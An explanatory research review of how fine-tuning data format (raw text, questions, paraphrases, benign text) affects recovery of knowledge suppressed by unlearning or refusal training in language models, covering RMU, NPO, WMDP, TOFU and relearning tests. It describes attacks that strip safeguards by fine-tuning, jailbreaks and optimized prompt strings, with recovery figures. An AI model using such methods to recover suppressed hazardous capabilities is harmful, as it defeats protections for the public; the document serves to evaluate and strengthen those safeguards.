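# How the format of fine-tuning data affects the recovery of suppressed capabilities in language models

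## Suppressed capabilities and the fine-tuning tests that try to bring them back

During pretraining, the long first phase of training, a large language model learns to predict text, some of which contains information its developer doesn't want it to pass on, such as how to attack a computer network or handle a dangerous virus. Developers commonly use two remedies afterward. *Refusal training* trains a model to decline harmful requests, whether or not it could answer them. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while keeping the rest. Neither is guaranteed to work, so evaluators test the safeguarded model by attacking it. One common attack is fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the model a little further on a small collection of text and checks whether the capability returns. The result can depend on the text used, which might be textbook passages,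 exam questions, reworded sentences or even unrelated material such as advice on baking bread.

### Suppressed or absent

A capability is suppressed if a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, still hold it but the model does not display it under ordinary questioning. It is absent if the weights hold nothing from which anyone could rebuild it. The model fails an exam in either case, so the exam can't distinguish them. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) classifies information as merely suppressed if any method can recover it.

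Their measurements show that two models with almost the same exam score can differ widely in how much jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a safeguard) recover. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and tested it on four-choice biology questions, where guessing earns 25%. The original model scored 69%. A method called RMU lowered the score to 25.0%, and one called SimNPO lowered it to 26.1%. They then tried a range of jailbreaks and recorded the best score that any of them reached, which was 28.1% for the RMU model and 60.1% for the SimNPO model. However, RMU also reduced this model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, from 60% to 40%. A model that withstands jailbreaks may still recover the suppressed knowledge after fine-tuning, which changes the weights themselves.

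Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the distinction exact. Take the question whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the correct answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The information is gone if and only if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, had the organization begun in 1949, the unlearned weights would not be predictably different. Evaluators have no direct way to read this quantity off a large model. What they can do is try hard to extract the answer and see how far they get.

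This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can filter requests, supervise any fine-tuning and repair the model afterwards. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAMPERBENCH* that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer enforce these defences, and only the protections it built into the weights beforehand remain. They also note that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples can be enough to remove refusals. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, a data note from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of only four months between January and late May 2026.

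### The methods in outline

An unlearning method needs two bodies of data. The *forget set* holds the content that the model should lose, and the *retain set* holds content that it should keep. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the common pattern as a single quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\ell_f(y|x;\theta)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}[\ell_r(y|x;\theta)].$$

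Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the text that follows it, and $\lambda$ is the weight the developer puts on keeping the rest of the model intact. The loss $\ell$ is a number that training reduces. Ordinary training uses the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model assigns to $y$, so lowering the loss makes $y$ more probable. The retain term usually uses this same loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

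*Gradient ascent* flips the sign and minimises $\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ on the forget set, which drives the probability of that text towards zero. The trouble is that this loss has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, watched models under gradient ascent lose their general usefulness within a short stretch of training and end in gibberish. *Gradient difference* adds a retain term to hold the model together:

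$$L_{GD} = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ it is gradient ascent again.

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) comes from a family of methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse answers and puts the forget set in their place:

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}[\log(1 + r^{\beta})],$$

where $r$ is the probability that the model now gives to the forget text, divided by the probability that it gave before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a setting that the developer chooses. This loss cannot fall below zero, and its push fades once the model finds the forget text much less probable than it used to. *SimNPO*, which Fan and colleagues proposed, drops the comparison with the old model and corrects for the length $|y|$ of the answer. In its default form it replaces $r^{\beta}$ with $\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}$.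 They had found that NPO removed short answers less well than long ones.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between prompt and answer, rather than on its output probabilities. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, at first under the name CUT. In that early version, they computed a direction that separated the prompt "You are a novice at" some subject from its expert counterpart, and pushed the activations on hazardous text in that direction. Later papers, including *TULIP* (2026), describe RMU as pushing them towards a random direction instead. A retain term, the squared distance between the new and old activations on harmless text, keeps those activations close to their original values.

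In its simplest form, refusal training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful request})$, which makes "I can't help with that" the most likely reply. No term in the formula targets the knowledge behind the answer that the model no longer gives. Some methods called unlearning are similar. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) includes one that trains the model to respond to forget-set questions with "I do not know the answer" or one of about a hundred variants. Evaluators should therefore check what a method does to the model before relying on its name.

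Li and colleagues recommended unlearning partly because refusals are easy to bypass. They argued that a model that has lost dangerous knowledge cannot output it, even after a successful jailbreak. That is true if the knowledge is gone, but if unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, it offers much the same kind of protection as refusal training, and perhaps no more.

### WMDP and TOFU

Much of the evidence on relearning comes from two benchmarks. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues built. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote the questions to test knowledge closely related to dangerous information, such as its precursors or components, and removed anything they judged too sensitive to publish. A low score therefore suggests that a model lacks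 the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not prove that it could help one.

The WMDP questions come with collections of running text to use for unlearning. For biology, Li and colleagues gathered the research papers from which they had drawn the questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub and kept the most relevant passages. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit was worth the damage to general ability. Their method never trains on the questions, because they wanted it to remove a whole field of knowledge from limited samples. WMDP therefore uses prose for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing. The method worked better when the retain set was ordinary encyclopedia text than when it came from neighbouring areas of biology or computing. Li and colleagues attributed this to the model relearning what it had just unlearned.

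For TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-answer pairs about each. Since no model has been trained on these authors before, the evaluator first fine-tunes a model on them and then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Unlike WMDP, TOFU provides a control, because the evaluator can train a second model without the chosen authors and compare it with the model that was supposed to forget them.

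Models may store facts learned in a brief round of fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger ran relearning tests on both kinds. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. For invented birthdays, which they had taught by fine-tuning as in TOFU, the figure was below 35% with gradient difference, though it stayed high with RMU. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that they had only one dataset of facts taught by fine-tuning. Still, TOFU's invented authors may be an easier test of a safeguard than facts from pretraining.

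### A relearning test, step by step

*Relearning* means fine-tuning an unlearned model and checking whether the forgotten knowledge returns. The evaluator acts as an attacker and fine-tunes the model on what is called the *recovery data*. Deeb and Roger's experiment is an example.

1. Suppress. They took Llama 3 with eight billion weights and applied an unlearning method to a set of facts written as plain sentences. They tuned its strength so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%, because a model that has forgotten everything is of no use to anyone.
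2. Choose the recovery data. They used 628 facts from the forget set, this time as multiple-choice questions, and kept 157 others back as held-out facts, purely for measurement.
3. Fine-tune. They trained the unlearned model on the 628 questions for six passes, at six different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and kept the best result.
4. Measure. They scored the model on the 157 held-out questions and compared it with the original model after the same treatment.

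The third step often gets too little care. A run with a badly chosen learning rate can fail to recover anything, and an evaluator may wrongly credit the safeguard or blame the data. Hossain and colleagues try 40 settings for every pairing of attack and model. They also cite Casper and colleagues, who noted in a review of the field that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, whereas independent testers find that the best defences last for several hundred.

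RMU has a similar history. Li and colleagues reported that simple classifiers trained on an unlearned model's activations did barely better than chance at recovering the answers. An automated jailbreak that broke the original model within 50 steps still failed on the unlearned one after 2,500. They took these results as evidence that the knowledge was not merely hidden. Their tests were fairly demanding, but none involved fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger later fine-tuned an RMU model that Li and colleagues had released, most of the lost accuracy came back.

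Researchers choose the format of the data in the second step, along with its other properties. Fan and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on a fifth of the TOFU facts that the models had forgotten, using the fifth with the shortest answers in one test and a random fifth in another. Models unlearned with NPO recovered the forgotten facts more readily when fine-tuned on the short answers, while models unlearned with SimNPO resisted both samples about equally well.

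### One fact in several formats

The table below shows the founding date of the World Health Organization in four versions, with an unrelated sentence for comparison. *Raw text* is running prose, such as an article or a textbook passage. *Question data* are open or multiple-choice questions with answers. *Benign data* contain none of the suppressed facts or behaviour. The last column concerns tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and predicts. Fine-tuning may train the model to predict only some of them.

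| Kind of recovery data | Example | Tokens that usually carry the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | The World Health Organization began its work in 1948 and has its headquarters in Geneva. | All of them |
| Open question | In which year did the World Health Organization begin its work? 1948. | The answer, "1948" |
| Multiple-choice question | In which year did the World Health Organization begin its work? A. 1946. B. 1948. C. 1949. D. 1951. Answer: B. | The letter "B", the letter with its answer, or the whole item |
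| Paraphrase of the raw text | Geneva is home to the World Health Organization, which dates from 1948. | All of them |
| Benign sentence | Bread dough rises because yeast gives off carbon dioxide. | All of them |

People use "format" to cover several features of such data that change from row to row. The most visible is whether the text is prose or a question. This alone can matter a good deal. Deeb and Roger recount that one way Lynch and colleagues got facts about Harry Potter out of a model that had supposedly unlearned them was to change the format of the questions.

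Wording can vary while the format stays the same, as it does between the raw text and its paraphrase. Maini and colleagues account for this in TOFU by scoring a paraphrase of an answer as well as the original, because a model trained on one phrasing gives that phrasing an inflated probability. In one example, the original answer says an invented author "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", while the paraphrase refers to her "primary literary genre". A model might become less likely to produce the original sentence but still retain the fact.

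Recovery data can also overlap in content with the test, though strictly speaking this is not a matter of format. The data may include the date the evaluator will ask about, other dates from the same forget set, harmless facts about international bodies, or only text about bread. If it includes the tested date, a correct answer afterwards is weak evidence of recovery, because the model may have just learned the date from that data. Deeb and Roger therefore use held-out facts in their second step.

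Recovery also depends on which tokens the loss is computed on, a choice that is easy to overlook because it isn't visible in the training text. Two evaluators can use the same multiple-choice file while one trains the model to predict only the answer letter and the other trains it to predict the question, the letter and the answer together. Deeb and Roger compared these two options and plain text across several unlearning methods and datasets, and found that training on the whole item recovered the most. Training on the letter alone would have made the same safeguards look somewhat stronger.

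In practice these choices tend to change together. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes one copy of an unlearned model on the WMDP biology papers and another on WMDP-style questions, and finds that the questions recover more of the suppressed capability. The questions differ from the papers in format, vocabulary, which facts they cover and how densely, and probably which tokens the loss is computed on. Any of these differences could explain the result. For a cleaner comparison, the evaluator could write the same facts in each format and keep the other factors constant. Deeb and Roger had the material for such a comparison, since they used GPT-4o to turn each multiple-choice question into several plain sentences.

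There is already some evidence that the choice of format matters. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that models tended to relearn from fewer samples when the recovery data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. Let $R(f)$ be the accuracy that an unlearned model regains after fine-tuning on format $f$. Because an attacker can try every format, a claim that the safeguard withstands fine-tuning is about the largest value, $\max_f R(f)$. A *single-format test*, which uses only one kind of recovery data, measures $R(f)$ for one $f$ and so gives only a lower bound on that maximum.

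The error can also go in the other direction. Feng and colleagues show that fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model to answer questions about things it never knew, which makes $R(f)$ too high and the safeguard look weaker than it is. Once this error is controlled for, a single-format test can only overstate the safeguard's strength. It might do so by a point or two, which an evaluator could accept, or by enough to make a suppressed capability appear absent.

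## Telling recovered knowledge from knowledge the test has taught

Fine-tuning can teach a model new facts as well as bring back old ones, so evaluators score the model on facts held out of the recovery data. The recovery data must not imply those facts either. For example, a statement that the World Health Organization turned fifty in 1998 implies that it was founded in 1948. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, allows relearning data that are closely or loosely related to the forget set, but requires that they lack the information needed to answer the test questions.

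### Independent facts, divided in two

Deeb and Roger built their test around this requirement. They start with a list of facts that the model knows and should lose. The facts must be independent, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them and the rest of the training data could not realistically guess the last. They divide the list at random into $T$, the facts that the attacker may use, and $V$, the held-out facts. The developer makes the model unlearn both sets. The attacker then fine-tunes the model on $T$ alone, a step Deeb and Roger call *retraining on T* (RTT), and the evaluator scores it on $V$.

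The attack works if the safeguard hides both sets in the same way. Training on $T$ then undoes the hiding, and $V$ comes back too. Since $T$ does not give away the answers in $V$, any that return must have been in the weights. This connects the test to the definition of removal as zero mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer. High accuracy on $V$ means that the mutual information is high. Accuracy near chance means only that it is probably low, because a better attack might still succeed. Deeb and Roger accordingly define the best unlearning method as

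$$U^* = \operatorname*{argmin}_{U}\ \max_{\text{Attack}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)}\left[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\right],$$

the one that leaves the strongest attack with the lowest accuracy on held-out facts, averaged over random splits. The maximum over attacks includes the maximum over formats, $\max_f R(f)$, since the format of the recovery data is part of the attack.

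Independent facts are hard to find. WMDP contains near-duplicates, such as two questions about the purpose of the same program in the same model of car, and groups of questions that test the same skill with different numbers. Deeb and Roger removed both kinds, using a measure of textual similarity to find the duplicates. Their threshold was so strict that it left only 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, and most of those removed could probably have been kept without compromising the test. They divided the MMLU questions by subject, so that the attacker trains on four groups of subjects and the evaluator tests on a fifth. A third dataset consists of questions about the years of twentieth-century events.

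Each dataset had five equal splits, four for $T$ and one for $V$. They ran the attack twice, with different choices of $V$, which gives a margin of error of at most about 5.5 percentage points. Their summary figure is

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}.$$

This ratio was at least 88% for facts from pretraining. Its scale does not start at zero, because a model that has lost all the tested knowledge can still get about 25% on four-choice questions by guessing. If the original model scores 60%, guessing alone produces a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of 52.8%, which is 79% of the way from guessing to the original score. That is still a poor result for the safeguard, but 88% overstates the recovery.

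### The birthday control

To check whether $T$ reveals anything about $V$, Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never seen their dataset of invented birthdays, which pairs random names with random years. Anything the model gained could only have come from the test. $T$ taught it next to nothing about $V$. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but they were reporting the highest score they could get, and with so few questions luck could account for much of the difference.

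The control also helps to interpret the recovery rates for birthdays that the model learned by fine-tuning and then unlearned. The rate was under 35% both with gradient difference and with a method that trains the model on sentences stating wrong answers. If the original model knows nearly all the birthdays, a model that never knew them would have a recovery rate of around 31%. A rate below 35% therefore suggests that little hidden knowledge remained after unlearning.

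Deeb and Roger tested whether RTT was simply too weak to recover the birthdays by building a model in which unlearning could not remove them. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the model's layers until it answered 98% of the questions correctly, then froze those layers and applied gradient difference only to the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to hide some birthdays while still giving others. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the forget set to 35%, and RTT quickly raised it to 83%. RTT can therefore recover hidden birthdays, at least when they are hidden in this rather artificial way, which makes it more likely that gradient difference removed the birthdays in the ordinary experiment.

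Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which further training can easily reverse. That would explain why invented facts can be an easier test than facts from pretraining, but RMU failed to remove the birthdays, so the method matters too.

Small flaws in such a dataset can change the results. In an earlier version, a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays, and RTT recovered the birthdays after unlearning. When Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery with gradient difference and the wrong-answer method disappeared. It isn't obvious why, since a second birthday for the same name doesn't reveal the first.

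Requiring independence also limits what the method can test. The method suits separate facts, but an ability such as programming can't be divided into pieces that reveal nothing about each other. And if a safeguard hid each fact in a different part of the network, making $T$ accessible might not make $V$ accessible.

### When a model improves on facts it never knew

Feng and colleagues argue that relearning tests often teach the answers. They turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each of its 200 invented authors, and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU existed, so it could not have known anything about these authors beforehand, yet its accuracy on held-out questions rose from roughly 50% to about 60%. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might well have called it recovery.

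They describe the questions as being about distinct people, which would make it surprising if training on some helped with others. But each author has ten questions, so this holds only if they kept each author's questions together when dividing the data, which they do not mention doing. If they divided the questions at random, more than 90% of the held-out questions in the largest run would concern an author who also appeared in training. Even with 100 training questions, the share would be about 37%. Training on a question that gives an author's genre or birthplace could easily help with another about the same author's prizes or books.

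Feng and colleagues conclude that TOFU has spurious correlations between its retain and forget sets. However, TOFU puts all questions about an author in the same set, so clues shared by those questions would not carry over to the other set, though other clues might. The untrained model already got about half the questions right, which suggests that many answers are guessable, and training may have taught it to guess better or to handle the format. Repeating the experiment with the questions split by author would show how much of the gain remains. Whatever the result, Feng and colleagues are right in their main warning that a rise in accuracy on held-out questions is not evidence of recovery until the evaluator knows how much a model without the knowledge would have gained.

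Their other argument concerns prompts and rests on counting bits. Łucki and colleagues had searched for a string of 100 tokens which, when placed before each question, would make an unlearned model answer WMDP's biology questions. The search used fewer than ten samples, and accuracy reached nearly 55%. With a vocabulary of almost 32,000 tokens, the string can carry about

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits},$$

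while Feng and colleagues estimate the information in the correct answers at

$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}.$$

The string is long enough to contain the answers, so the model might have read them from the prompt instead of recalling them.

The string certainly has enough room for the answers. The estimate of the bits needed is even too high, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right by chance. By a standard result in information theory, reaching 55% on questions with four equally likely answers takes at least 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total. But the search used the correct letters for fewer than ten questions, which amount to less than 20 bits. Unless those questions reveal the other answers, the rest must have come from a model. That could have been the original model rather than the unlearned one, since the search also favoured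 strings that brought the unlearned model's activations closer to the original's. This is a real weakness in the attack as evidence, but a much narrower one than the bit count suggests.

Feng and colleagues support the argument with an experiment in which they overfitted a copy of a small Llama model to the WMDP biology questions. They used seven of the questions to optimize a string on that copy, then gave the string to the model they had copied. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The overfitted copy had been trained on all the answers, so the string could have transferred some of them. It could also have helped the model use knowledge it already contained. Repeating the search on a copy overfitted to wrong answers would help separate these explanations. If the resulting string also raised accuracy, it would be unlikely to have done so by transferring answers.

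In fine-tuning, the weights can hold so much information that measuring their capacity is of little use to an evaluator. Counting the answers that the recovery data contain or imply is more useful. Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may add, though they admit that their own measures of it are rough.

### Which control each format needs

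An evaluator can often remove leaked answers from question data by hand. This is difficult with other formats, where it is safer to give a reference model the same fine-tuning and see what it gains.

| Recovery data | How the test can teach the answers | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Question data | Repeated facts, several questions about one person, practice with the exam format | Split by person or topic, and fine-tune a model that never knew the facts |
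| Raw text | Passages that state or imply the tested facts | Fine-tune a model that never knew the facts on the same passages |
| Paraphrases | A reworded copy of a held-out fact | Keep all versions of a fact on the same side of the split |
| Benign data | Stray mentions of the facts, practice with the exam format | Search for overlap, and fine-tune a model that never knew the facts |

The easiest reference is the original model, which Deeb and Roger use in the denominator of their recovery rate. It shows how much the attack could achieve if unlearning had done nothing, and it roughly cancels out the benefit of practice with the format. However, it cannot expose leaked answers. If the recovery data contained every answer in $V$, the original and unlearned models would both approach a perfect score, and the recovery rate would approach 100% even if the safeguard had removed all the knowledge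 being tested.

To detect teaching, the evaluator needs a model that never knew the facts, ideally one retrained from scratch without them. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, give such a model the same further training and subtract its gain. With accuracy $A$ in place of their ranking score, the calculation is

$$\text{Leakage} = \left(A^{\text{after}}_{\text{unlearned}} - A^{\text{before}}_{\text{unlearned}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{after}}_{\text{retrained}} - A^{\text{before}}_{\text{retrained}}\right).$$

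They worked with knowledge-graph embeddings rather than language models. These embeddings represent people, places and the relations between them as lists of numbers. The subtraction matters there because facts in such a graph predict one another, so even the retrained model correctly predicts some of the missing ones. After subtracting the retrained model's gain, a model unlearned with one method still regained about as much as the method had removed. For language models, Fazel and colleagues cite a finding by Yoon and colleagues that a model retrained without facts about fictitious authors regained none of them under benign fine-tuning. The correction may therefore be zero with benign data, but an evaluator has to run the control to know that.

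A retrained model, which never saw the forgotten class, can also gain more from relearning than the unlearned one. *UNO* (2025) reports this for image generators that had to forget a class of pictures. After the relearning attack, every unlearned model produced fewer forgotten images than the retrained model did with handwritten digits, but more with photographs of celebrities. The figures come from single runs with 128 generated images each, so small differences mean little. Still, the digit results show that a method may make a class harder to learn than it would be for a model that had never seen it.

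Retraining takes little compute for TOFU or the birthdays, because the evaluator only has to repeat a short round of fine-tuning or leave it out. For facts from pretraining, the evaluator has to pretrain another model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*, pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. The computing contract for all the pretraining runs cost $476,000. They released the models and suggest using them to study unlearning. An evaluator could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and use a filtered one as the reference.

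The filtered models show that a model can lack the tested knowledge and still score above 25%, the score expected from random guessing. Before any attack, the more strictly filtered model scored 39.9% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 52.8% for the unfiltered model. Many of the questions contain clues to the answer, and always picking the longest choice scores 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues left out the 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the choices alone, the scores were 34.7% and 43.2%. An evaluator who treated everything above 25% as surviving knowledge would find such knowledge even in a model trained without most of the relevant documents.

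They also measured how much practice with the exam format raises scores. They trained the unfiltered model and a more lightly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training data, after removing any that might teach the biology in question. On the harder questions, the unfiltered model gained 2.1 points and the filtered model 2.0, so the gap of almost ten points between them hardly changed. Both models had already seen many exam-style questions late in pretraining, which may be why they gained so little. A model that had seen fewer, as Phi-1.5 may have, could gain more.

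Raw text needs this kind of reference most. An evaluator can check a question against the held-out list because it tests one fact, but a research paper contains hundreds of facts, some only implied, and nobody can reliably list them all. The problem is worse with WMDP, because its biology corpus includes the papers its questions came from. The answer letters to all 1,273 biology questions take up only about 320 bytes, less than the abstract of one paper, and O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens from this corpus in their attack. If such an attack is run only on an unlearned model, the result can't show whether the model recovered the knowledge or learned it from the corpus.

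Evaluators can distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge by comparing an unlearned model throughout fine-tuning with a filtered model, whose pretraining data excluded the subject. Enough training on papers that contain the answers should eventually teach both models, so an early lead for the unlearned model is better evidence of recovery than its final score. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training far better than models with safeguards added after pretraining. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text instead, the filtered models' scores on the biology questions did not change, whereas the added safeguards quickly failed. Wikipedia text could not have taught the answers, so the models with added safeguards must have recovered knowledge they already had.

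Scores can rise even when the training text contains no correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the biology corpus with false information, and mixed the result into the last phase of pretraining. This often raised the filtered models' scores, though the researchers had expected it to make the models more ignorant. They suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions that gave away the answers. Checking the recovery data for leaked answers would not have detected this problem, but a reference model trained on the same text would have shown the gain.

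A filtered model is an imperfect reference. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and their strict filter took out over 8% of all pretraining documents. The filtered model may therefore lack harmless background that would help it learn from a biology paper, and the comparison would then exaggerate recovery. Documents that slipped through the filter would lead it to understate recovery. The models are also small and not very capable by current standards, so a method validated on them would still need testing on the model the developer plans to release.

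### Two different recovery rates

The name "recovery rate" also belongs to a quite different calculation. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, propose unlearning the forget set in stages, one part after another, and want to know whether this makes an existing method such as RMU more robust. They compare the layered version $P$ with the ordinary version $Q$:

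$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{P \text{ after relearning} - P \text{ after unlearning}}{Q \text{ after relearning} - Q \text{ after unlearning}}.$$

All four terms in Qian and colleagues' formula are accuracies. A value of 1 means the layered version regains as much as the ordinary one, which may be a lot or very little. In Deeb and Roger's formula, a value of 1 means the unlearned model does as well after the attack as the original. A rate of 0.88 is therefore a poor result for a safeguard in Deeb and Roger's test, but a slight improvement on the ordinary method in Qian and colleagues'.

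One of Qian and colleagues' experiments shows how much the two measures can differ. They divided WMDP questions into three parts, fine-tuned on the second and tested on the first. Ordinary RMU went from 27% after unlearning to 41% after relearning, a gain of 14 points. The layered version went from 15% to 31%. Since 15% is below the 25% expected by chance, they measured the gain from 25% and counted 6 points, which gives a recovery rate of about 0.42. Without that adjustment, the gain would be 16 points and the rate 1.14, and the layered version would seem less robust than the ordinary one. Deeb and Roger's formula also requires the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. If that were 60%, the recovery rate would be 52% for the layered version and 68% for ordinary RMU.

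Other evaluators report the raw gain in accuracy. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) does this for versions of Llama 3.1 8B unlearned on WMDP, and reports a gain of 27 points for RMU. Some other methods gained little, but only because they had damaged the model so badly that it could do little of anything, so a small gain alone doesn't show that unlearning was robust. Gains are also hard to compare when models start from different scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore relies on accuracy on held-out facts after the attack, and also compares methods at points where unlearning had brought the models to nearly the same score. An evaluator can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing accuracy before and after fine-tuning for the unlearned model and every reference model, along with a measure of general ability.

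## Choosing between raw text and questions with answers

Deeb and Roger's attacker fine-tunes on multiple-choice questions. Evaluators often choose this format because training on questions reliably raises scores on similar questions. While testing their own defence, layered unlearning, Qian and colleagues also tried raw text, and in many of their tests it recovered more of the suppressed capability than questions did.

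### Layered unlearning

To explain why fine-tuning on some forgotten facts brings back others, Qian and colleagues suppose that unlearning leaves the facts in the weights and adds an *inhibitor*, a mechanism that suppresses them in certain contexts. If a single inhibitor covers the whole forget set, an attacker who removes it by relearning any part of the set also recovers the rest. Layered unlearning is meant to create several inhibitors that cover different parts.

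The developer divides the forget set at random into parts called folds, here A, B and C, and applies an existing method such as RMU in three stages:

1. Unlearn A, while retaining B, C and the ordinary retain set.
2. Unlearn A and B, while retaining C and the ordinary retain set.
3. Unlearn A, B and C, while retaining only the ordinary retain set.

With $k$ folds $F_1, \dots, F_k$, a retain set $R$ and an unlearning method $U$, stage $i$ turns the weights $\theta_{i-1}$ into

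$$\theta_i = U(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\; R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k).$$

In the first stage, the model has to lose A but keep B and C, so it must learn to distinguish A from the other two. Under the hypothesis, this produces an inhibitor $I_A$ that acts on A alone. The second stage adds $I_{AB}$, and the third adds $I_{ABC}$. An attacker who relearns B removes $I_{AB}$ and $I_{ABC}$. This also brings back C, which only $I_{ABC}$ was suppressing, but $I_A$ still suppresses A. An attacker who relearns A removes all three inhibitors and recovers everything. Relearning a fold therefore recovers the folds unlearned after it but not those unlearned before it, so the fold that the developer unlearned first is the safest.

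A small classifier of points on a plane behaved this way. After ordinary unlearning, relearning B raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same relearning raised it to only 30%, while relearning A still restored accuracy on B to 96%. But in a one-layer transformer trained on sequences of three symbols, layering protected each fold when the other was relearned. Qian and colleagues conclude that this model formed fully independent inhibitors, and that the direction of protection depends on the unlearning method. They may be right, but a hypothesis that allows for either result is harder to test.

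The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion weights. Relearning fold B of WMDP with multiple-choice questions restored less of fold A after layered RMU than after ordinary RMU (recovery rate 0.42). On fold C, however, the layered model scored 50% and the ordinary one 46%, so layering protected A but left C slightly more exposed. A went through three stages of unlearning, but this is less likely to be the only reason it was safer, because the weight on forgetting A had fallen to almost zero by the third stage. The evidence for an inhibitor is the pattern of scores, and nobody has located one inside Zephyr. Layered RMU takes more computation than ordinary unlearning and needs careful tuning at every stage.

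### Raw text against multiple-choice questions

Qian and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on some of the folds, using either the multiple-choice questions or the corresponding text, and always tested it on multiple-choice questions from the other folds. They don't describe the text in detail. Each fold had its own text, so it probably consisted of short statements like those Deeb and Roger generated from the questions, rather than the research papers in WMDP's biology corpus. "Raw text" may therefore mean something much shorter here than an article or a textbook passage.

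On WMDP, raw text beat questions by an average of 5 percentage points for ordinary RMU. For layered RMU, the gap was 10 points when the attacker relearned a later fold and the evaluator tested an earlier one, and 6 points when the order was reversed. The table extends the comparison to other methods and datasets. Each figure in the table is a simple average of the six results in which the attacker relearned one of three folds and the evaluator tested another. Qian and colleagues publish the individual results but not these averages. *RMU-Split* is a variant of RMU that pushes the activations for each fold towards a different random direction.

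| Dataset | Unlearning method | Accuracy after questions | Accuracy after raw text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% | +4.8 |
| WMDP | Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% | +8.0 |
| WMDP | RMU-Split | 39.0% | 50.8% | +11.8 |
| WMDP | SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% | −0.3 |
| WMDP | Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% | −0.2 |
| MMLU | RMU | 51.3% | 64.2% | +12.8 |
| MMLU | Layered RMU | 42.8% | 54.7% | +11.8 |
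| MMLU | RMU-Split | 51.8% | 63.2% | +11.3 |
| Years | RMU | 55.5% | 58.0% | +2.5 |
| Years | Layered RMU | 43.3% | 42.7% | −0.7 |
| Years | RMU-Split | 54.2% | 48.2% | −6.0 |

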